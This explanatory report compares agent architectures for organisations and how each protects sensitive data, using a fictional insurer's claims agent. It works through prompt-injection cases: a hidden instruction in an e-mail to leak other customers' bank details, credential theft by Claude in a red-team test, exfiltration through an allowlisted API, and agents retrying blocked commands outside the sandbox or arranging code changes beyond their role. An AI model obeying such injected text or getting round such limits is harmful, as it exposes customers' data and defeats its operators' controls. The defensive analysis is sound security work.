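# Architectures for LLM-based agents in organisations and how each protects sensitive data

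## How an organisation's data passes through an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with ordinary software, reading data and taking actions towards a goal. The model only takes in text and produces more text, while the software around it looks up records, sends messages and makes payments. Organisations use agents for work such as customer service, invoicing and programming, and many of these jobs need data that outsiders should not see. Protecting that data depends partly on the architecture, which determines which part of the system is allowed to fetch a record and which part can stop it from leaving.

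A fictional insurer uses an agent to handle its claims mailbox. The agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up claims, drafts replies and can issue refunds of up to £50. In the simplest version, nobody checks the drafts before they are sent. A customer writes that the insurer underpaid her claim for a burst pipe by £30.

### The loop

The harness is the software that connects the model to everything else. It first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. Here, the context consists of the insurer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the customer's e-mail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a finished message or a tool call, a structured request to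 run a function. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the whole context back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

In the burst pipe example, the model's first response is a request to fetch the customer's claim. The harness queries the claims database and appends the record to the model's input, including her address, her bank details and the assessor's notes. The second response is a request for a £30 refund, the third is the reply to the customer, and the fourth is a statement that the work is done. To request the record, the model writes only a function name and some arguments. The harness then queries the database using a credential, the key or token that makes the database accept the query, so the model never accesses the database itself.

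OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that credentials should stay out of the context. Anything in the context can appear in the model's output. A valid credential also doesn't show that an action is authorised. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The payment system may well accept the vendor and the amount, even though nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

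The usual way to connect a harness to many systems is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. This figure does not measure the number of users, but Anthropic also reported more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

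In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as one for the mailbox and another for the claims database. On the agent's side, a host application runs one client for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its arguments. The harness puts that list into the context, and when the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing, but recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

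MCP standardises how a call is sent, but the host and the server decide whether to allow it. Since July, each request over the web has also carried the name of its tool in a header, so a gateway (a proxy through which an organisation routes its agents' calls) can allow or block the request without reading its body. Someone still has to install the gateway and write its rules. An agent's own sandbox may not cover MCP tools. The one in Codex limits the files and networks a command can reach, but it covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must provide their own protections.

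### Where the copies end up

By the time the customer receives her £30, copies of her bank details exist outside the claims database. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information in such a system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that classical data governance deals with the first. A rule about who may open the claims database does little to protect copies held elsewhere.

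The nearest copy of the data is in the model's context, where it normally stays for the rest of the session. If the agent answers the next e-mail in the same session, the first customer's details are still in the context when the model writes to the second. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) count this build-up among the main weaknesses of agents that serve several groups of users, and their design assumes that a model may leak anything in its context. If they are right, an organisation can reliably withhold a record only before it enters the context. Starting a fresh session for every e-mail is a simple first step.

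Unless the insurer runs the model on its own machines, the harness also sends the context to the model's provider at every step. It sends the burst-pipe e-mail four times and the claim record three. Bolin acknowledges that the total sent grows quadratically. If each of *n* steps adds one page, the harness sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pages in total, so a forty-step task sends 820 pages even though the final context is only forty pages long. Providers can instead store the conversation and accept a reference to it, which avoids resending the record but leaves it with the provider. Codex does not use that option, in part because some customers have chosen an arrangement in which OpenAI retains none of their data. Even if the insurer runs the harness in-house, prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may still go to whoever runs the model, according to OpenAI's guide.

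Tool servers receive less data because, under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and a server should get only the information it needs. However, the model writes the arguments for each tool call, so it can still send data the server doesn't need. For example, if a postcode-checking tool accepts free text, the model could send it a bank account number. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore recommend showing the user a tool's inputs before sending the call.

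Many agents also have a memory, notes that the harness saves in one session and loads into later ones. Data copied into these notes remains after the session ends. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists writable memory as a way attackers can plant instructions that also persist beyond the session.

An agent's logs can also hold sensitive data. OpenAI recommends that they record at least who started the task, which tool the agent used, where the data went, who approved it and what changed. In the same guide, OpenAI warns that storing prompts and context can create its own privacy obligations, and advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content. An insurer that logs every context in full creates a second claims database, probably with more readers and weaker access controls than the first.

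The last copy is the reply itself, which leaves the organisation for good.

### Instructions inside the data

A second e-mail arrives the same morning. A human reader sees only a question about a cracked windscreen. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for the AI assistant to look up the twenty most recent claims and include the names, addresses and bank details in its reply. The colour does not hide this text from the model, which receives it with the rest of the e-mail.

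This is prompt injection, an attack in which the agent reads content that contains instructions and the model follows them as if its user had given them. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the attacker prompts the model directly to get forbidden output. Here the insurer is both the user and the victim. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

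In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the name "prompt injection" leads web developers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. They stopped SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

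A harness can label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and system and developer messages rank above the user's. But the model receives these labels as more tokens in the same sequence, and when it follows them, it does so because of training. David C regards such training as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one. The training can make a successful attack less likely, but he doubts that anything will reduce the likelihood to zero.

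Filters that screen incoming text have a related problem, since there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, and the arithmetic supports him. If one attack in twenty gets through, an attacker who sends twenty e-mails has about a 64% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. They won't be quite independent, but e-mails are free and the attacker can send two hundred. David C expects attackers to need several tries and sees failed tool calls as an early warning, so he suggests logging the model's input and output, potentially in full. OpenAI wants companies to minimise that same material. An insurer that follows David C's advice should protect the log as carefully as the claims.

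Dehghantanha draws the practical conclusion: whoever runs an agent must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the model follows the white paragraph. It produces a call to the claims search, and the database returns twenty records because the agent's account can read claims. The reply then goes out because the agent can also write to customers. All of this happens without a stolen password and within each system's permissions.

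Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its legitimate access on their behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

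Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and could not indicate which authority it was using at a given moment. He proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user could then give the compiler a capability for his own file, but not for the billing file, because he would not have one.

An agent has the compiler's problem in a worse form. Programmers can rewrite a compiler to distinguish between the parties it serves, but a model takes in the insurer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one text, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Part of Hardy's remedy still applies, because the limits can be enforced outside the model. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information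 from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While handling a customer's e-mail, the insurer's agent would then be able to open only that customer's claims, so the writer of the white paragraph could obtain only his own file. OpenAI's guide uses the term "blast radius" for the harm still possible after all enforced controls have been applied, and this restriction reduces it from the whole claims database to a single customer's claims. The insurer would need to know who really sent the e-mail, and to decide whether the agent acts under its own account or with someone else's permissions.

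### Three properties, at most two

According to Willison, an agent is open to this kind of theft when it combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Data can leave through an e-mail, a web request, an image that loads from an attacker's address, or a link that somebody clicks. Willison reports that vendors who fixed such flaws in their own products mostly did so by closing the outward channel, but they cannot do that for a customer who combines tools from several sources.

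The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes such combinations easy. Its maintainers write that risk therefore depends on the whole session, not on any single server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They cite a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code to extract private data. Whether a tool for searching e-mail is safe depends on what else the agent can do. MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only, but the labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can apply that one to a tool that deletes files.

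Meta, in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), made a design rule out of Willison's observation. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's, which matters for the insurer. A fraudulent refund steals no data, so it falls outside his combination, but it changes state, so Meta's rule covers it.

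The insurer's agent needs all three properties to do its job. It could avoid untrustworthy inputs only by ignoring mail from the public. Without private data, it could explain how to make a claim but not what had happened to one. The remaining option is to restrict its actions, so that the agent drafts the reply and a clerk sends it and releases the refund. This is a sensible place to begin, but it requires a clerk to pay attention to every e-mail. Attention fades, and Meta itself mentions the user who blindly confirms a warning. OpenAI discusses a very similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and adds that requiring approval to send a response does not undo what the agent has read or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. For example, the draft could contain an image that loads from an outside address when the clerk opens it.

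### Who decides, who holds the keys, who can refuse

Organisations divide authority in such a system in three main ways. In the direct design, the model chooses each action and reaches the mailbox, the claims and the refund system with credentials available to it. There is no separate check on its calls, so only the model itself or the target system can stop a bad one. In the proxy design, the model still chooses, but its calls pass through separate software that allows, changes or refuses each one under rules the insurer has written. This software can also hold the credentials. In the orchestrated design, an ordinary program fixes or constrains the steps. It fetches the claim with its own credentials and calls the model for bounded jobs, such as sorting the e-mail or wording the reply. The white paragraph cannot make the program fetch twenty other people's claims if the program has no step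 for doing so.

These names are not an industry standard, and the same word can mean different things. Arceo and Narsing recommend "server-side orchestration", meaning that the loop runs on a server that enforces the organisation's access rules. The model still picks the tools, so their system is closer to a proxy design than an orchestrated one.

Products mix the designs too. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software, describes Claude picking the tools, as in a direct design. But developers can block particular tools or attach hooks, pieces of their own code that inspect, change or stop a call before it runs. When a call is blocked, Claude receives the refusal as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An insurer that adds a page of such rules to a direct design has most of the functions of a proxy. Arceo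 and Narsing expect a different kind of hybrid, in which the server handles authorisation and audit logs and the client keeps control of how the agent is put together.

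## The direct design: the model holds the tools

The direct design is the loop from the burst-pipe example with nothing added. The organisation first chooses the tools and the accounts they use. The model then decides which records to open and in what order, and the harness runs any call the model writes with the account's full access.

Coding agents work this way. A developer reports a bug, and the agent searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries something else. Nobody could specify these steps in advance, because each depends on the result of the previous one. The makers limit what the agent's commands can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a developer's computer have no network access by default and can write only inside the current workspace, and Codex asks before exceeding these limits. Claude Code,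 Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar restriction that is off by default.

Workplace assistants run the same loop on office systems. Claude Cowork reaches a company's mail and documents through connectors, which are MCP servers. An administrator enables each connector for the organisation, and each employee then authorises their own account, as Jason Clinton explains in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026). Clinton defends this design and, as Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also has to deal with its risks.

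OpenClaw, an assistant that people host on their own machines and message through chat apps, has looser defaults. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands on the host run without approval prompts, and that an agent outside a sandbox can read other users' conversations on the same installation. On most chat channels, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. But everyone who can message an agent with tools can use its permissions, so the developers support its use only by groups whose members trust each other. With OpenClaw, every customer who writes to the insurer's claims mailbox would share the agent's access to the claims database.

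### Who runs the loop and who holds the keys

A company can run the harness itself, either on employees' computers or on a server. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a toolkit for the server version, in which the company's application runs the loop. The company then keeps the credentials. On an employee's computer, the credentials are often the employee's own. For example, local MCP servers that Claude Code starts run with the employee's full access.

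The provider can also run the loop. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced such a service in September, and Anthropic has one called Claude Managed Agents. The company using the service supplies instructions and tools, and the provider runs the harness, stores the session and can supply the machine where the agent runs code.

Both providers offer a vault for credentials. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how its vault handles a key that a program would normally read from its environment. The agent's machine holds only a placeholder, and Anthropic swaps in the real key as the request leaves, so the agent never sees it. If a program trades its key for a temporary token, however, the token comes back to the agent's machine in plain text. More importantly for the insurer, the vault stops an attacker from stealing the database key but does not stop the agent from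 using it, so the agent could still carry out the instructions in the white paragraph of the windscreen e-mail, which only require it to use the key.

| Where the loop runs | Who holds the tool credentials | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's computer | The employee, often on the same computer | The context at every step |
| The company's server | The company | The context at every step |
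| The provider's platform, with the provider's sandbox | The provider, in a vault | The context, the stored session and the agent's working files |
| The provider's platform, with the company's sandbox | The provider's vault and the company, between them | The context and the stored session, including any file the agent reads |

In the last of these arrangements, only the sandbox is self-hosted. The agent's commands run on the company's machines, while the agent loop stays with the provider. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also describes tunnels to MCP servers inside a private network, so the company doesn't have to expose its databases to the internet. The records returned through the tunnel still enter the model's context.

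Retention rules also differ. OpenAI's *Agents API* says that the service keeps session state, stores data only in the United States and does not support Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps none of a customer's data. This is true even with a self-hosted sandbox. Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, but makes an exception to its retention rule for self-hosted agents. A British insurer may choose between the services based on data location alone, before it considers prompt injection.

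### The case for letting the model choose

The best argument for the direct design is that it can do work nobody planned for. Clinton gives the example of an agent his team built for security incidents, which could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report afterwards. In November 2025 the team replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause in an error trace before the human on call had arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code changes, and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Anthropic now uses this kind of hand-off routinely.

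A program with fixed steps would have stopped at the report. Defenders of the design also like that the improvement required no work beyond switching to the new model. Clinton expects better models to make elaborate scaffolding and meticulous prompts obsolete, and warns that companies that rely on that scaffolding and those prompts for control will then lose it.

I think the example also gives a cautious buyer something to worry about.

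The team had approved an agent that could not change code, and a new model found a way to get code changed. Clinton recommends setting access limits that don't depend on what today's models can't do, and in this case the limits held. But he rated the agent's exposure to untrusted content as "none", because it read only internal logs and internal chat. That rating may be too low, since logs often contain text that outsiders typed, and the insurer's agent is far more exposed because it reads mail from strangers all day.

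Direct agents are also quick to build. OpenAI advertises a working agent from a single API call, and one customer it quotes, Long Lake, says it sets up agents in hours. Another, Ciridae, says its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. OpenAI chose these testimonials, and Ciridae was comparing the service with its own earlier agents, so Ciridae's scores are weak evidence of how a direct agent compares with an orchestrated program.

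Clinton writes that refusing to let staff use agents produces "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents to company systems anyway, with no monitoring and usually no off switch. OpenAI makes a similar point about controls that get in the way of legitimate work. This is a strong argument for offering staff some approved agent, but a weaker one for the direct design in particular, unless the alternatives are so slow or limited that people avoid them.

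### A system prompt is not an access control

The insurer might tell the agent in its standing instructions, or system prompt, never to show one customer's details to another and never to refund more than £50. Both instructions are worth writing because they prevent mistakes, but neither will reliably stop an attacker.

An access control is a check in ordinary software. The claims database compares the account with a list of permissions and returns or withholds the record, however persuasive the request is. A system prompt, by contrast, is only text in the model's context, and the record is already in that context before the model generates a response that might reveal it.

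Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three colleagues. They advise companies never to treat the model as a security control, to apply the user's own permissions when the agent retrieves data, and to filter the results before the model receives them.

If the £50 refund limit exists only in the prompt, a well-written e-mail might obtain £500. Enforcing the limit in the refund system means one call can cost the insurer at most £50. Twenty calls could still cost £1,000, so the insurer needs a daily cap too. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls.

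Removing a tool is another real limit, because the model cannot call a function that the harness doesn't offer. For example, administrators of Claude Cowork can let a mail connector draft messages but not send them. Removing tools works less well for agents with a browser or a command line. Clinton notes that an agent without a delete tool could still delete a production resource through an engineer's browser.

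Training is a stronger defence than prompting. Current models refuse most injected instructions in tests, and OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence. The same page tells users to keep hard enforcement wherever they could not accept the damage from a failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that training, like prompting, affects what a model tends to do but not what it can do.

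Training a model does not always protect sensitive data, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt contained an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so its source was not suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

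### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running the agent's commands. The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files those commands can open and which network addresses they can reach. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out a developer's login keys, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and get network access.

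A command sandbox suits coding agents because they do so much of their work through commands. But Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's file tools follow separate permission rules. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and in some modes no person has to approve the retry. Administrators can turn off these retries. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs, and suggests putting a container or virtual machine around it.

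Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and Anthropic found that corporate security software could not monitor activity inside it. Customers can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Clinton calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. A hijacked agent still has to send the data somewhere, and Clinton writes that such a list leaves no destination under the attacker's control. Anthropic had already encountered a counterexample in Cowork, where the list had to include Anthropic's own API for the product to work. Someone reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's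 Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

Anthropic's engineers now assume that approving a domain permits the use of every function it offers. To fix the flaw this creates, they used a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. An insurer that approves a file-sharing site has the same problem, and probably can't make the site's owner fix it.

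OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow outbound access by default, unless the customer disables it or lists the permitted hosts. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A company that adopts the hosted service should change the default to match OpenAI's internal practice.

### Human approval

Permission prompts are meant to catch what the sandbox misses, but users rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

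Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

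Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. That could explain some of the low overall rate. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, and a clerk who approves replies all day is in much the same position as a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

The alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews each tool call. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Codex also offers a reviewer agent, but sends approval requests to the user by default. With these reviewers, coding agents are moving towards the proxy design, although the check relies on a model's judgement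 and can miss dangerous commands.

People answer some approval questions better than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge than a line of shell code. The reviewer's expertise matters too. The insurer's clerk can read a letter, but Anthropic notes that office workers often can't tell what a command will do, while developers usually can.

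### The windscreen e-mail in a direct design

Suppose the insurer runs its claims agent on its own server, with tools for the mailbox, the claims search and refunds. Any customer may write in, so the agent's account can open every claim. The windscreen e-mail arrives with its request, in white text, for twenty other people's details.

If the model resists, it looks up the windscreen claim and answers the question. Only the model's judgement prevents a leak, because the database would have returned all twenty claims to that account. There may be no failed tool call to warn anyone, and unless the model reports the hidden text, the log looks like that of any other e-mail.

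If the model complies, the twenty records go to the model's provider with the next request. If the agent can send mail, the reply it sends includes the bank details. A command sandbox doesn't help because the agent has not run a command, and a list of approved destinations doesn't help because it has to include the insurer's mail server.

If the agent had no send tool and a clerk released each reply, this attack would probably fail, since twenty strangers' bank details are hard to miss. But an attacker who expects a clerk can ask for a single account number, presented as a claim reference, which would look normal unless the clerk checked the digits. Even when the clerk refuses to release a reply, the agent has already read the records, and copies remain with the provider and in the logs.

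The insurer can start a fresh session for every e-mail, limit the agent to writing drafts, and enforce the refund cap in the refund system. These steps take little work and reduce how much data can leak and how much money can be lost. But the agent's account can still open every claim, and nothing between the model and the database checks whether a claim belongs to the person who sent the e-mail.

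## The proxy design: a policy layer between the model and its tools

In the direct design, the agent uses an account that can open every claim, and nothing checks whose claim it is opening. The proxy design adds that check. The model still chooses every action, but its tool calls go to a separate program, which compares each one with the insurer's written rules and then forwards, changes or refuses it. These rules stay the same even if an e-mail influences the model's tool calls.

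### Two kinds of gateway

Companies use the word "gateway" for two products. A model gateway sits between the harness and the model's provider, while a tool gateway sits between the harness and the tools.

LiteLLM began as a gateway to models. A company runs it on its own server, and it gives the company's applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. Each team gets a virtual key with its own list of models, budget and rate limit. The gateway can reroute traffic when a provider has a problem, and it can filter requests, for example by masking personal data. agentgateway's *Cost controls* describes similar limits on tokens and dollars for each user or key.

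A tool gateway can control whether the agent may pay a refund, since the call to the refund system passes through it. None of the measures above do this, and a spending limit on model use wouldn't help, because a £500 refund takes about as many tokens as a £5 one.

The two are easy to confuse, partly because vendors combine them. LiteLLM's server now also handles traffic to MCP tools, with the same keys and spending records. A proxy on the model's traffic can also check tool calls, because every call begins as text in the model's response. Google released a preview of such a check in November, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026). If the model's response contains a forbidden call, Google's software replaces the whole response with a denial message before the agent can run anything. Buyers should therefore ask which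 calls a gateway can refuse rather than rely on the product's name.

### One call through the gateway

To look up the windscreen customer's claim, the agent sends the call to the proxy, which behaves like an ordinary MCP server. In the *Mandato* (2026) design, the proxy then opens its own connection to the real server, so developers only have to change the address the agent connects to.

The gateway first identifies the caller. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in front of dozens of MCP servers at a large company. Employees sign in through the company's usual login, and the gateway keeps the resulting token and returns only a session reference. An unattended agent, such as the insurer's, signs in with its own service account and cannot obtain a token in an employee's name. When an agent acts for an employee, the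 token identifies both.

The gateway then passes the caller's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to a policy engine, conventional software that uses written rules to decide whether to allow the call. The engine can also require a person's confirmation, in which case the call waits. *Mandato* keeps the part that intercepts calls very small and has it refuse a call whenever something goes wrong.

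The gateway attaches the database key only after the call is approved. In Kumar and colleagues' design, administrators load a service account's key into the gateway when they register the server, so the key never passes through the agent's machine or the model's context. If an employee started the call, the gateway first checks that the employee may use the service account. Without that check, anyone who could reach the tool would gain the account's full powers, just as users of Hardy's compiler gained the compiler's powers.

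The claims database then runs the query under its own permissions. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway controls whether a caller may reach a tool, and the system behind it controls which records the caller may access. An account that can open every claim therefore keeps that access unless the insurer writes a rule in the gateway or the database to restrict it.

The record returns through the gateway, which can remove fields before the harness adds the result to the context. The insurer could remove bank details here, since they aren't needed to answer a question about a windscreen. They would then not appear in the provider's copy or in any log of the prompts.

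Finally, the gateway logs the caller, the tool, the arguments and the decision. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which the gateway refuses the action if it cannot reach the log store.

### A policy for the claims mailbox

The insurer's first policy could be this short:

- Refuse every call that no rule below allows.
- The agent may search the claims database.
- The agent may send a reply only to the e-mail address on the claim's file.
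- The agent may refund up to £50 on that claim.

"The claim" here means the claim the current session is about. A conventional program chooses it before the model starts, by matching the e-mail to a customer, and the model cannot change that choice.

In Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, the rule about replies would look roughly like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
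  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendReply",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("address_on_file") &&
  context.input.recipient == principal.getTag("address_on_file")
};
```

The model supplies the recipient, so an attacker may have influenced that value. The address on file comes from a signed token that the insurer's own software issued for the session. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same separation in its shop-discount example, where the customer's tier comes from the token and the order quantity from the model.

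Now the agent handles the windscreen e-mail. It answers the customer's question and addresses the reply to him. The recipient matches the file, so the reply goes out.

Suppose instead that the hidden text contains an instruction to send twenty claims to an outside mailbox, and the model complies. The recipient doesn't match, so the gateway refuses the call and returns an error. It also logs the refusal, which is the kind of early warning David C wanted.

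The writer of the actual white paragraph instead asks for the details in the reply. This writer is a customer with a claim and an address on file. The agent searches for the twenty most recent claims, as the second rule permits, and writes to the address on file, as the third rule requires. The gateway forwards both calls, and the message gives the customer twenty strangers' bank details.

The best fix is to change the search rule so that the agent can look up only the claim that the session concerns. Other records then never enter the context, so no reply can contain them. The customer's own file can still hold things he should not see, such as an assessor's suspicion of fraud or another driver's telephone number, and a rule about addresses does not stop the agent from revealing these to him.

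### Default-deny and the languages for rules

The first line of the policy applies default-deny, so the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. An insurer using default-deny has to list the useful calls, whereas allowing everything by default would require it to predict every harmful one. If it forgets a useful call, a task fails and somebody complains. According to Help Net Security, the guidance by Rittenhouse, Johnson and their colleagues describes default-deny on tool calls as the most critical pattern for securing agents, and names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to run it at scale.

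*AEGIS* (2026) runs Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, inside an open-source gateway to enforce limits on agents' requests. It catalogues each tool in advance with the help of a language model, and treats requests for uncatalogued tools as out of scope for the policy. Those tools probably haven't been reviewed either, and an organisation that wants default-deny would have to change how AEGIS handles them.

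Cedar has a narrower purpose and a simpler structure. When an administrator attaches a Cedar policy to AWS's gateway, the gateway blocks everything the policy does not permit. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it, whatever their order. If the policy would always refuse calls to a tool, the gateway can also leave that tool off the tool list, so the model gets no indication that it exists.

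The language has no loops and no stored state, so other software can analyse a set of rules mathematically. AWS gives the example of one rule that permits refunds under $100 to gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. Each looks sensible alone, but together they block every refund the first rule was meant to allow. In a subtler example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

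Automatic checks cannot detect when a rule misstates what the business wanted. If a clerk types £500 where the insurer meant £50, the policy is still consistent. AWS also offers a service in which administrators describe a rule in English and a model translates it into Cedar, and the same limit applies there. The checks catch invalid tool names and impossible conditions, but someone still has to read the translated rule.

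### Progent: a new policy for each task

A policy that covers all of an agent's work has to permit more than any single task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and conventional code checks every call against it.

In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that e-mail. The task on the list is to summarise the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.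 The policy has no rule for sending e-mail, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent then posts the summary.

A model that rewrites the policy after reading outside content could itself be manipulated by an injection in that content. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the current one refuses. Any other change needs approval. Progent sharply reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and 6% of policy updates in those tests needed approval.

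*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) criticises Progent for feeding unrestricted outside content to the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that hostile tool results could loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's current version addresses much of this objection, because a deceived model can propose a dangerous permission but cannot grant it. The decision then rests with whoever approves expansions. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, although a person who sees few prompts may read them more carefully.

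The 6% figure probably understates how many approvals an insurer would face. Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan or policy partway through, but almost every task in the claims mailbox requires one. The only trusted instruction is to answer the next e-mail, and what that involves depends on what a stranger wrote. A policy written from that instruction alone could safely permit little more than opening the message.

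Fixed rules suit this agent better because every claims e-mail needs the same few tools. Progent also supports fixed rules. It applies them before the policy for the task, which cannot allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

### One place to set the rules

The company that Kumar and colleagues describe went from no MCP servers to dozens within a year. Each team chose its own login arrangements. Some servers had none because their builders considered them internal, and others used one key for every caller. When an employee left, someone had to contact each team to remove that person's access. Finding out who had used which tool on a given day meant combining a dozen incompatible logs.

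The gateway replaced this with one login, one place to revoke access and one log. When security reviewers asked what every agent had done on behalf of every user in the previous month, a single query answered them. This centralisation is the strongest argument for the proxy design, and it becomes stronger with each agent a company adds. AWS accepts that checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts, but argues that security logic scattered across many tools becomes hard to audit. If the insurer ran ten agents and wanted to cut the refund limit to £40, it could edit one rule without changing any of the agents.

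The rules also stay in force when the model changes. Anthropic's incident agent found a way to get code changed as soon as the team gave it a newer model. A gateway would have applied the same rules to both models.

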